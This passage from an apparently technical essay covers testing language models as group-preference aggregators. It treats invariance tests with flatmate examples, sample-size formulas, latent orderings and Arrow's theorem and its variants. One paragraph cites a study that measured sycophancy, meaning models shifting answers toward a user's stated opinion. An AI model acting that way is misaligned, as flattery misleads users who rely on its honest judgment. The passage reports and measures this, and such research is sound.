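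The experimenter should also vary the order of the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), all but one of the open-weight models favoured the first option on the menu to some degree. In the same study, the models did worst on a different condition also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the other options on the menu not change how likely a single chooser is to pick one option relative to another.

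A model could therefore fail the third-option test because of how it handles sets of options rather than how it combines people's preferences. One check is to give it only Ana's statement, change her opinion of the quiet night, and see how often it misstates her ranking of the party and the dinner. Failures that appear only when the prompt includes all three flatmates' statements are better evidence about aggregation.

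Name swaps work best when the prompt doesn't make it obvious that names are being tested. The models Lukk tested nearly always split the money equally when only the names differed, but when the stories differed too, the typical model did so in 2 percent of comparisons by race. Swapping Ana's and Cal's names between two separate requests is closer to the design with different stories, because each request contains three different statements.

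Researchers should also report the results for each pair of speakers. In *Silent Arbitration*, the models' one-sided answers were split almost evenly between the two personas, 52 to 48 percent. But in one conflict between a buyer and a seller, 48 percent of responses sided with the buyer and 14 percent with the seller. An overall average could hide a similar bias towards one flatmate.

### What a changed recommendation proves

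An invariance condition must hold for every possible profile, so finding one case where the ranking stays the same doesn't establish it, though a single changed ranking can refute it. For example, maximin still chooses the quiet night when Cal becomes calmer. But if Ana becomes more emphatic instead, her utilities for the party, the dinner and the quiet night might go from 7, 6 and 4 to 7, 5 and 1, which preserves her ranking and relative gaps. The lowest utilities for the three options are then 0, 3 and 1, so maximin switches to the dinner.

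Testing more profiles makes it less likely that a failure goes unnoticed but can't rule it out. If a rule's ranking changed in 3 percent of profiles, a test of 100 random profiles would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding no change.

Even a clear failure refutes an invariance only if the new wording had the intended effect. The happier wording is especially risky, because a cheerful Cal may sound more flexible as well as better off. A safer version changes the well-being of someone who has no stake in the decision. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that under any class that forbids level comparisons, an indifferent person's well-being can't affect the ranking.

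Suppose a fourth flatmate, Dee, is away on Friday and doesn't mind what the others do. In one version she writes that her trip is going wonderfully, and in another that she has lost her luggage and is miserable. Majority voting, the sum and the normalised sum give the same ranking in both versions. If Dee's utility in the second version is −1 whatever the others choose, she is the worst-off person under every option, so maximin ranks all three options equally and no longer favours the quiet night. Leximin breaks the tie using the utility of the next worst-off person, Cal, and still picks the quiet night. The test can therefore separate maximin from leximin, which the main battery does not do.

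### Separating a real effect from noise

A recommendation may also change by chance. Du measured this by repeating identical prompts for 250 profiles in which the sum and maximin disagreed. Du also presented the same ratings as a choice of restaurant or trip. The table shows how often the recommendation differed from the first one.

| Model | Identical prompt | Restaurant version | Travel version |
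|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

Claude's answers changed as often when the prompt stayed the same as when it used the restaurant setting. For GPT and Qwen, the restaurant version raised the rate of changed answers by more than 7 points over identical repeats. Without the repeats, Claude would have seemed the most sensitive to the setting, so a rewording has a measurable effect only if answers change more often than they do on identical repeats.

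The number of groups an experimenter needs depends on the size of the difference. Suppose identical prompts change the outcome 10 percent of the time and calmer wording changes it 25 percent of the time. Call these rates p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄. The usual formula for the number of groups in each arm of the experiment is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

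The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula then gives 2.24 / 0.0225, or about 100 groups per arm. In one arm, the model would receive the same prompt twice for each group, and in the other it would receive each group's statements once as written and once reworded.

| Change rate for identical prompts | Change rate for reworded prompts | Groups per arm |
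|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 100 |
| 20% | 35% | 138 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |

Detecting the same 15-point difference takes more groups with a noisier model such as Claude, and detecting small effects takes far more. Running five tests also gives five chances of a false alarm. Testing each at a threshold of 1 percent instead of 5 keeps the overall risk at about 5 percent, but it raises the first figure in the table from 100 to 149.

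Another option is to send the flatmates' original and reworded statements 100 times each. This could show that the model violates an invariance for this one group, but not how common such violations are. Either way, recording the direction of each change helps, because noise can move recommendations both ways, while the sum predicts only a move from the dinner to the party when Cal becomes calmer.

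Each test should use several versions of the calmer or more emphatic statement, because repeating one wording doesn't show whether the result depends on it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much models' answers shift when a user expresses an opinion or disputes an answer. Rewording the opinion changed the effect by at most one percentage point for most models, but rewording a hedged objection changed it by 20 points for Claude Sonnet 5. In four of nine models, the effect didn't rise steadily with how confident the user claimed to be, so more emphatic words don't always have more influence.

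### When a model has several orderings

The predictions assume that a model follows one rule, with some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. Under a broad class of statistical models with one ordering and random noise, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

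The models' choices often broke this pattern. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured killing the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model that has up to five orderings and draws one at random for each choice. In most cases it predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the isotopes. One ordering was enough for some language models, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas.

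Other evidence is less favourable to the idea. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, across 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, one ordering matched the more frequent choice in every pair. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of orderings. But when they averaged each model's choices across sets, four of the five models appeared to fit both descriptions, so averaging created a regularity that was often missing from the individual sets. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

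Chawla and colleagues found their broken patterns within single wordings and presentation orders, but their fitted mixtures don't account for wording or presentation order, so some of the apparent orderings could be responses to either one. Zhou and Ackerman also found that a single set of utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. The findings are compatible, since one ordering can predict most choices and still miss a consistent minority.

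None of these experiments asked a model to combine several people's preferences. If an LLM aggregator switched between rules, for example by using the sum 60 percent of the time and maximin the other 40 percent, the battery could misclassify it.

| Test | Switching between the sum and maximin | One rule with weights of 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | dinner 60%, quiet night 40% | dinner |
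| Calmer speaker | party 60%, quiet night 40% | party |
| Happier speaker | dinner 60%, party 40% | party |

The last column shows the rule that counts the worst-off person's utility three times, the next person's twice and the best-off person's once. Both models fail both tests, so someone who recorded only the failures might conclude that each model follows a single rule requiring cardinal full comparability. The experimenter must look at how each model's answers to the same prompt are divided to tell the models apart.

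Du's figures allow a rough check for this kind of switching. A model that follows the sum with probability p, and maximin otherwise, should answer a repeated prompt differently 2p(1 − p) of the time. Claude's choices matched the sum 44 percent of the time on random ratings, which predicts different answers in about 49 percent of cases, but the actual figure was 20.4 percent. For Qwen the prediction is 48 percent and the actual figure 10. If the repeated profiles were typical, Claude and Qwen were not choosing between the two rules at random with the same odds each time, and much of the variation must come from the ratings, as it would under a rule that gives extra but not absolute weight to the lower rating. For GPT the prediction is 9 percent, close to the actual 8, so occasional random use of maximin would fit.

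### What recommendations cannot reveal

Even with unlimited data and no noise, we can't always tell whether a model's recommendations come from how it reads words or how it combines utilities. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the badly off, can make the same recommendations as a utilitarian who gives them no extra weight but reads "unbearable" as extremely bad. The prioritarian reads the flatmates' grades as in the original table and adds their square roots.

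| Grade | Prioritarian's utility | Its square root | Utilitarian's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbearable | 0 | 0 | −5.3 |
| tolerable | 3 | 1.73 | 2.8 |
| fine | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| pleasant | 5 | 2.24 | 5.1 |
| good | 6 | 2.45 | 6.1 |
| great | 7 | 2.65 | 7 |

The utilitarian's numbers come from multiplying each square root by about 4.65 and subtracting about 5.3. Doing this to everyone's scores doesn't change which option has the higher total.

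| | Party | Dinner | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian's total | 5.10 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| Utilitarian's total | 7.8 | 13.9 | 12 |

The utilitarian and the prioritarian both rank the dinner first, the quiet night second and the party last. They would also agree about any other group that uses these six grades, no matter how many statements an experimenter reworded. But the utilitarian only has to compare gains and losses, while the prioritarian also needs a fixed zero and comparable levels.

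If v turns a word into a utility and g gives extra weight to low utilities, the model adds up g(v(word)). A tester can infer this combined score from the model's recommendations, up to a common change of scale, but not how much of it comes from v and how much from g.

The same problem affects comparisons of units. Caradonna and Raines show that the most widely studied methods for aggregating preferences over gambles are each equivalent to adding utilities in a different implicit unit. If a model's choices match the normalised sum, its method may leave out how strongly people feel, or it may add utilities on the assumption that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart. Under that assumption, Cal's "unbearable" and Ana's "fine" describe equally large drops from their favourites.

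Looking at how often a model makes a choice doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model ranks the dinner above the party 90 percent of the time at first, and 70 percent after Cal uses calmer words. As with annotators' choices, either a smaller difference in utility or more noise could explain the change. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) removes this ambiguity by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, but this convention doesn't measure how much is at stake.

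### When new words are news

The model may also treat a reworded statement as evidence that the speaker's well-being has changed. Morreau and Weymark distinguish such a change from a change in the scale used to describe well-being. If Cal uses calmer words and the model switches to the party, it may have inferred that he actually minds parties less now. It would still be comparing his loss with the others' gains, but with a lower estimate of his loss.

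A model that keeps recommending the dinner is harder to interpret. It might be using a rule that ignores strength of preference, or it might be summing utilities but treating Cal's milder wording as politeness. In the second case, the utilities it assigns stay the same, and so does its recommendation. If all three flatmates start to write "perfect" instead of "great", the model may likewise attribute the change to a livelier chat rather than to larger gains. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence against interpersonal comparisons than the predictions suggest.

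### Partial remedies

One remedy is to ask the model about each person separately. It could read only Cal's statement and score his three options from 0 to 10, then do the same for Ana and Ben. The experimenter could then check which rule, applied to these scores, produces the model's group recommendation. If the utilitarian in the example used 0 for "unbearable" and 7 for "great", the other four grades would be squeezed between 4.6 and 6.5, while the prioritarian's would still be evenly spaced from 3 to 6. Scores matching either pattern would be evidence about where the extra concern for Cal comes from.

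This works only if the model uses the same strengths when it makes a recommendation. Ford and colleagues' models gave conflicting values for one person when the question changed, and they advise designers to check such values against the judgments of real people. A 0 to 10 scale that means the same thing for everyone also supplies a comparison that the model might not have made on its own.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between the preferences language models show in separate tests and how they behave. They used 15 standard tests to measure the models' concern for themselves, other players, equality and the environment, then had the models play three games in which these concerns conflicted. Preferences measured in the tests did not consistently predict behaviour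 in the games. Preferences estimated from the games themselves were better predictors. A model of preferences and decision errors fitted to one game predicted choices in the others with some success.

An experimenter could take the same approach to LLM aggregators by jointly estimating the strengths of words, the aggregation rule and the noise from many recommendations, then predicting recommendations for new groups. Good predictions would support the overall description of the model's behaviour, but they wouldn't distinguish a prioritarian model from a utilitarian one, because both descriptions predict the same recommendations.

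Another remedy is to state circumstances that determine what is at stake, and vary them separately from the wording. Suppose Cal either has Saturday free or starts a shift at six in the morning. In each case, he complains about parties either calmly or emphatically. If the model takes his words literally, his utilities are 3.6, 3.9 and 4 when he is calm, and 0, 3 and 4 when he is emphatic. A utilitarian model might judge his loss from his words or from his schedule.

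| Cal's words | Cal's Saturday | Sum, judging by words | Sum, judging by schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | free | party | party |
| calm | early shift | party | dinner |
| emphatic | free | dinner | party |
| emphatic | early shift | dinner | dinner |

As long as Cal's ranking and relative gaps stay the same, majority voting and the normalised sum pick the party in all four cases, and maximin picks the quiet night. A model that responds to the shift but not to the emphasis is comparing stakes and treating strong language as style. In the calmer-speaker test alone, that model would appear to ignore strength of preference.

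The experimenter has to choose the circumstances carefully. In Lukk's experiment, models gave less money to people whose own conduct had caused their problems. If Cal needed sleep because he had stayed out the night before, a model might discount his loss as his own fault. A shift assigned by his employer avoids this, though the model could still favour him because work seems a better reason than taste. The experimenter could check for this by giving Ana a shift too, starting late enough that a party wouldn't affect it.

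Even then, a model that treats a short night before work as an equal loss for Ana and Cal relies on the kind of stipulation List calls normative.

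## What Arrow's theorem implies for a model that makes no comparisons

Suppose an LLM aggregator gives the same ranking however calm, emphatic, happy or miserable Cal sounds, as long as his order of preference stays the same. If it treats everyone's statements this way, it behaves as if ordinal noncomparability were true. Arrow's theorem limits which other conditions such a model can satisfy. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli 2022) states the theorem for social welfare functionals. With at least two people and three options, no functional that ranks the options for every utility profile can satisfy weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives, non-dictatorship and ordinal noncomparability together.

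Under independence and ordinal noncomparability together, a rule that ranks the party against the dinner can use only who prefers the party, who prefers the dinner and who is indifferent.

### From everyone to one person

One standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups. A group is *decisive* for x over y if the rule ranks x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever the others prefer. Weak Pareto makes the three flatmates together decisive for every pair of options. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

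First, a group that decides how the rule ranks one pair of options also decides how it ranks every other pair. Suppose the rule ranks the party above the dinner when Ana and Ben prefer the party and Cal prefers the dinner. Now suppose Ana and Ben rank the party first, the dinner second and the quiet night third, while Cal puts the dinner first. The rule ranks the party above the dinner by assumption, and the dinner above the quiet night because all three flatmates do. By transitivity, it ranks the party above the quiet night.

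The result doesn't depend on how Cal ranks the party and the quiet night. Since the rule can use only people's orders for those two options, it must rank the party above the quiet night whenever Ana and Ben both prefer it, which makes them decisive for that pair.

The same reasoning applies to a second profile, in which Ana and Ben rank the quiet night first, the party second and the dinner third, while Cal puts the party last. Here the quiet night must beat the dinner. Repeating these two steps shows that Ana and Ben are decisive for every pair, in both directions.

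Next, the group shrinks. Take the profile that produced a cycle under majority voting.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | party | dinner | quiet night |
| Ben | dinner | quiet night | party |
| Cal | quiet night | party | dinner |

Ana and Ben both prefer the dinner to the quiet night, so the rule ranks the dinner higher. If the rule also ranks the party above the quiet night, Ana has prevailed alone, because Ben and Cal prefer the quiet night. If it doesn't, the quiet night ranks at least as high as the party, so the dinner ranks above the party too. Ben has then prevailed alone, because Ana and Cal prefer the party.

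Either way, the group's ranking of some pair matches one person's preference even though everyone else prefers the opposite. By the first step, that person is decisive for every pair, which makes them a dictator.

The argument works for any finite number of people. Suppose we split a decisive group into two parts and give everyone in the first part Ana's ranking, everyone in the second Ben's, and everyone outside the group Cal's. One of the two parts must be decisive. If we start with everyone and keep splitting whichever part is decisive, we eventually reach a single decisive person.

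### Why finer measurement of each person doesn't help

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds if cardinal noncomparability replaces ordinal noncomparability. A model that makes no comparisons between people therefore can't avoid the theorem by also using the relative sizes of each person's own differences in utility between options.

The reason is short. Independence leaves only two numbers per person, and cardinal noncomparability allows a separate rescaling and shift for each person. Suppose someone's utilities for two options are p and q, with p larger. To turn them into any other two numbers r and s, with r larger, multiply both by

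(r − s) / (p − q)

and then add whatever constant brings the first one to r.

Cal's utilities for the dinner and the party are 3 and 0. Dividing them by 30 and adding 3.9 gives 4 and 3.9. The rule must treat both pairs of utilities alike, so it can't distinguish a party that Cal finds unbearable from one he likes almost as much as the dinner. The size of the gap between his two utilities is meaningful only relative to another gap in his utilities. That comparison requires a third option, which the rule can't consider because of independence. Sen's comment that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", which Baccelli quotes, refers to this failure of cardinal utilities to avoid Arrow's result without comparisons between people.

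### Giving up independence

The normalised sum avoids Sen's result by violating independence, as in the third-option test. Suppose Ana and Ben each have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for the party, the dinner and the quiet night, and Cal has 0, 10 and 5. Ana and Ben then learn that the quiet night would include a film they have both wanted to see, which raises their utility for it from 0 to 9.5. If each person's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, this change moves the party above the dinner in the total, although nobody's original utility for either has changed.

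| Rescaled utilities | x (party) | y (dinner) | z (quiet night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben before the news, each | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cal, before and after | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total before | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Ana and Ben after the news, each | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total after | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The dinner wins before the news and the party wins after it, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Ana and Ben each still rate the party one point above the dinner, but that point was a tenth of their range before the news and is their whole range after it.

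Ana could have caused the reversal alone. If her utility for the quiet night rises to 9.5 and nothing else changes, the party beats the dinner 2 to 1.9. She wants the party, so she has a reason to praise the film even if she doesn't care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this risk of strategic voting as a drawback of violating independence.

### Changing an option and deleting it

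Arrow's independence condition applies to pairs of profiles with the same options. Deleting an option is different because it changes the set of options but not anyone's utilities.

In this example, deleting the quiet night happens to have the same effect as the news about the film. If the quiet night drops out before the news, Ana's and Ben's utilities of 10 and 9 become 1 and 0, and the party beats the dinner by 2 to 1. But if a model rescales utilities over a fixed list of evenings, including those that aren't available, deleting the quiet night from the menu changes nothing, and the dinner stays ahead by 2.8 to 2. The news about the film still reverses the result, so this rule violates independence even though deleting an option doesn't change how it ranks the others.

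A model can also satisfy independence and still change its choice when an option is removed. Suppose it adds up utilities when there are three options and takes a majority vote when there are two. On each menu, its ranking of the party and the dinner depends only on people's utilities for those two, so it satisfies independence. Yet when the quiet night is removed, its choice switches from the dinner, which led by 28 points to 20, to the party, which gets two votes out of three.

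Arrow defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after an election, arguing that the winner should depend only on how voters rank the surviving candidates. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, replies that although the dead candidate is irrelevant as a candidate, how voters ranked the others against that candidate may still be informative. Because of this distinction, someone testing a language model can test independence by editing what the flatmates say about the quiet night while keeping it as an option, but not by removing it from the prompt.

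### Cycles, a single voice and narrower inputs

A model that keeps independence and uses only people's rankings must violate another of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce cycles. With three people and three options, it does so in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings, or about 6 percent.

Some applications could run into this problem. Suppose an app asks a model about two options at a time and includes only the flatmates' opinions of those two. The model can't use what they think of the third option, so independence holds by design. If the model also ignores strength of preference, follows unanimous preferences and doesn't always side with the same flatmate, Arrow's theorem guarantees that its pairwise answers will fail to form a ranking for some profile. If the app names a winner after two comparisons, nobody will notice the failure, because the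 third comparison is never made.

Weakening the transitivity requirement slightly doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1969 result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about rules whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties need not be. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, it must be an *oligarchy*, in which a set of people decide whenever they all agree, and each of them can stop an option from ranking above one they prefer. If all three flatmates belong to the oligarchy, every pair of options in their original profile is tied because Cal disagrees with the other two about each pair, so the model couldn't recommend any option over another.

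A model could instead always follow one person's preferences, such as the account holder's. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. It may be right for a personal assistant taking suggestions from its owner's friends, but it is hard to defend for three people who share a flat equally.

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to restrict which preferences people can have. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The flatmates' original tastes fit this pattern, with the options ordered from loud to quiet. With an odd number of people, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

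Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that evidence from deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a discussion, is consistent with this, but that more research is needed. A group chat might have a similar effect on preferences about how noisy an evening should be. Restaurants differ in price, cuisine and distance, so there is less reason to expect preferences about them to fit a single line.

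### When the model names one option

Arrow's theorem is about rules that produce a group ranking, but an assistant often returns just one recommendation. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a counterpart for rules that pick a single option. It replaces independence with *strategy-proofness*, which means that nobody can get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. If a rule picks a single option from people's rankings without using chance, and more than two options can win, then either the rule isn't strategy-proof or one person always gets their favourite of the possible outcomes.

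Language models use chance, in the sense that the same prompt can produce different recommendations. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studies rules that turn strict rankings into a probability for each option. He proves that any strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which is either *unilateral*, meaning that it depends on only one person's ranking, or *duple*, meaning that it can choose only between two fixed options.

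Gibbard then adds an efficiency condition: an option must get zero probability if there is another option that everyone prefers to it. With at least three options, the lottery then contains only dictatorships. This is a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives them their first choice. A stricter condition requires that no other lottery would give everyone higher expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind their rankings. Under that condition, the same person must be dictator every time.

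These theorems assume that people submit rankings, but the flatmates write messages. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) extends the main result to any finite set of messages, which includes everything people could write within a character limit. If everyone, whatever their utilities, has a message that serves them best no matter what the others write, then the system again works as a lottery over unilateral and duple rules when people send those messages. So even a model that understands every message perfectly can't spare its users from wondering how to word their messages unless it uses such a lottery.

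Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, stay closer to Arrow by keeping independence. They study rules that assign probabilities to the options for every set of available options and every profile of individual rankings. The rules must satisfy a probabilistic version of independence and give zero probability to an option if everyone prefers another available one. They must also satisfy *regularity*, which means that adding an option can't raise the probability of one already available. Peleg and Pattanaik find that the distribution of power under such a rule is "almost completely" characterised by weighted random dictatorship, in which one person is picked at random to decide and some people may have a better chance of being picked than others.

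Random dictatorship is much fairer than ordinary dictatorship. Brandt (2017) notes in *Rolling the Dice* that the version in which everyone has an equal chance of being the dictator is used in practice to assign objects to people. But it can satisfy fewer people on average than a majority vote. If the choice is only between the party and the quiet night, Ana and Ben each get their way two thirds of the time and Cal one third, so the average chance of getting one's way is 5/9. A majority vote would raise that average to 2/3 by always satisfying Ana and Ben, but would leave Cal with no chance.

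*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that, with m ≥ 3 options, any strategy-proof rule with no random-dictatorship component must sometimes give a probability of at least 1/m to an option that everyone likes less than some other option. Choosing uniformly at random does no worse by this measure, since it gives every option a probability of exactly 1/m.

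Given the flatmates' original statements, a random dictatorship with equal chances picks the party two thirds of the time and the quiet night one third. It never picks the dinner, even with unequal chances, because the dinner is nobody's first choice. If a model recommends the dinner in a sizable share of its answers, it isn't a random dictatorship, so it must be responding to something besides the flatmates' rankings or violating one of the conditions. Occasional changes in a model's recommendation, like those Du recorded, don't show that it is choosing a flatmate at random and following that person's ranking.

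### When failures are rare

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one profile produces a failure. A model also encounters only some of the possible profiles, so a failure in one out of a billion would hardly matter. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) gives a minimum probability of failure when each person independently has any of the six strict rankings of three options with equal probability. If a rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto and has no dictator, its results are intransitive with probability at least 1/6ⁿ, where n is the number of people. This minimum is 1 in 216 for three flatmates but about 1 in 3.7 quadrillion for 20 people, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a larger group would ever encounter an intransitive result.

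Quantitative versions of the theorem close this gap. Write P(F) for the probability that a rule F gives a non-transitive result, and D(F, G) for the probability that F and another rule G give different results. The first such theorem comes from Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*. It covers rules on three options that satisfy independence and are *balanced*, which means that each option in a pair comes out ahead exactly half the time. In Mossel's notation, there is a constant K such that

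if P(F) < ε, then D(F, G) < Kε for some dictator G.

So a balanced rule that almost never cycles almost always agrees with one person. (Mossel also counts as a dictator someone whose ranking the rule always reverses.)

Mossel's own theorem drops the balance condition and allows any number of options, k. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, the same for groups of every size, such that

if F satisfies independence and P(F) < δ, then D(F, G) < k²ε for some G that satisfies independence and is always transitive.

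δ can be exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is a positive constant. Mossel also describes every possible G. Each one sorts the options into blocks and ranks the blocks in a fixed order, whatever people prefer. A dictator ranks the options within any block of three or more, while a block of two can be ranked by any method, including a majority vote. For example, a model that always put the quiet night last and let the majority decide between the other two would never produce a cycle, but it would ignore a unanimous wish for a quiet night.

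Keller improved the bound in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2010). If P(F) is at most C(ε/k²)³, with a different constant C, then F is within ε of such a rule. The cubic dependence on ε is optimal up to logarithmic factors. But C is extremely small. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) gives an estimate of the constant with ten million in an exponent. These theorems rule out a method that becomes nearly perfect as groups grow, but they give no useful estimate of how often a particular model would fail.

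A model that always returns a ranking can't produce a cycle, so its failures must be violations of independence. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) covers this case, following a suggestion by the computer scientist Noam Nisan. A random profile is drawn, then redrawn with each person's order of two chosen options kept the same. If the group's order of those two options changes with probability at most 2δ/k² for every pair, the rule is within ε of one of the rules Mossel describes, where δ is the value that the quantitative theorem gives for ε. The third-option test could estimate this probability for a language model if the experimenter varied the statements widely enough.

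The theorems assume that people's preferences are independent and, in the basic versions, that every ranking is equally likely. Mossel extends the result to cases where each ranking is as likely as its reverse. These assumptions don't suit a group of friends, who often have similar tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make majority cycles much rarer. Measuring how often a model fails in practice would require testing it on statements from real groups.

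### Whether a good rule should satisfy independence

Some theorists think that a good rule should violate independence. Pearce imagines a sympathetic observer who receives only people's rankings. She cares about what each option would be like for each person and treats the rankings as evidence of this. Her preferences are complete and consistent under uncertainty, and she can form them for any profile of rankings. She prefers whatever everyone prefers, and she treats people symmetrically, so nobody is a dictator. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that she violates independence. Pearce concludes that the information that independence excludes is valuable to every observer like her, and that the theorem is a result about discarding information, not a paradox.

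Pearce credits the economist Piotr Dworczak with an example from the Bible. Two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. If the first woman would rather give the baby up than see it die, and the second would rather see it die than give it up, Solomon gives the baby to the first. If their attitudes were reversed, he would give it to the second. In both cases each woman most wants to keep the baby herself, so her ranking of the two real options doesn't change. Solomon's decision depends on how the women rank a third option, cutting the baby in half, which he has no intention of choosing.

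Sen was more cautious about drawing conclusions from other options. Ranking many options between x and y may suggest a large gap, but many options can also fit into a small one. The film example supports his caution. Learning about a film reveals nothing about how much Ana and Ben prefer a party to a dinner, yet the normalised sum gives that preference ten times the weight. Pearce's argument supports using third options as evidence, but not a formula that treats every change in them as evidence. A language model that knew about the film could, in principle, distinguish the changes that are evidence from those that aren't.

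The argument is also strongest when rankings are the only information available. Pearce accepts a different independence condition in the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, because the utilities there already carry rich information about any two options. Cal's word "unbearable" may also give a model richer information than a ranking would, but a model that weighs it against Ana's "great" has begun to compare people's utilities.

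*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen 2015) objects to Arrow's independence condition because it excludes strength of preference. In Lehtinen's earlier models of elections, strategic voting made the candidate with the highest total utility win more often, because broadly supported candidates attracted more strategic votes than those with passionate supporters and many enemies. If this is right, the opportunity for strategic voting is a weaker reason to insist on independence. However, Lehtinen treats it as obvious that the candidate with the highest total utility is the best one, which a supporter of maximin would reject.

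### Whether some comparison is unavoidable

Most theorists now reject the idea that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of welfare, though many once accepted it, and Arrow and Sen originally blamed the impossibility on the lack of such comparisons. The Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except independence under ordinal noncomparability, and the normalised sum does the same under cardinal noncomparability. On this view, one can avoid the impossibility by giving up either noncomparability or independence.

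Baccelli agrees that the original claim is false but argues that a broader version is true. In the film example, the dinner was 90 percent of the way from Ana's worst option to her best, and the quiet night was 50 percent of the way for Cal. We can rescale Ana's and Cal's utilities separately without changing either figure, so a rule can compare the two figures even under cardinal noncomparability. The normalised sum does this, using the third option to calculate the percentages. The Borda count instead compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, which Baccelli classifies as a comparison of personal data other than welfare.

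Relaxing independence isn't an alternative to comparing people, because other options make these comparisons possible. Baccelli proposes that a rule with no dictator that respects weak Pareto relies on comparisons of welfare exactly when it departs from ordinal noncomparability, and on comparisons of other personal data exactly when it departs from independence. If so, Arrow's theorem implies that such a rule must rely on at least one of these two kinds of comparison.

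One family of rules avoids Arrow's result without giving up independence or coordinating people's scales. If each person's utility scale has a meaningful zero and all utilities are positive, the only permitted change is to multiply a person's utilities by a positive number. Such rescaling can't turn every pair of numbers into every other pair, so Sen's argument fails. The Nash product then satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. Baccelli argues that the Nash product also compares welfare, because proportional gains are comparable between people.

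Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered the idea that social choice requires comparisons of *something*. They suggested that it might not be very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that the broader claim still identifies what all the escapes from Arrow's theorem have in common. He calls his general theory a sketch, and it covers many rules but not all.

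For a language model, the disagreement is partly about what "makes no comparisons" means. The normalised sum needs no comparisons as input, but by Baccelli's criterion a model that followed it would still compare welfare. Majority voting is harder to classify. When tastes line up, as the flatmates' originally do, it satisfies independence, weak Pareto, non-dictatorship and ordinal noncomparability. By his criterion it would then involve no comparison, though he thinks such restricted cases shed little light on the question. Yet a model that recommended the party on this basis would give Cal's horror of parties the same weight as Ben's mild liking for them.

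## What follows if the model does compare people

Suppose the model's recommendation does change when Cal sounds calmer or happier. The model then departs from ordinal noncomparability, so Arrow's theorem no longer implies that it must violate one of the theorem's other conditions.

Independence leaves two utilities per person, one for each option being compared. Without comparisons between people, these show only which option each person prefers. With a shared unit, they also show that Cal gains three times as much as Ana loses when the flat switches from the party to the dinner, and no permitted change to the utilities alters that ratio. If levels are comparable, they show that Cal at the party is worse off than Ana at the dinner, and no permitted change alters that either. Both facts concern only the party and the dinner, so a rule can use them without using anyone's utility for the quiet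 night.

Comparisons therefore make more rules possible, but not many more. Theorists have worked out which ones remain once a rule must also meet some of these conditions:

- *Anonymity*: if people swap their whole rows of utilities, the group ranking stays the same.
- *Strong Pareto*: an option that is at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high, and it ranks higher if anyone strictly prefers it.
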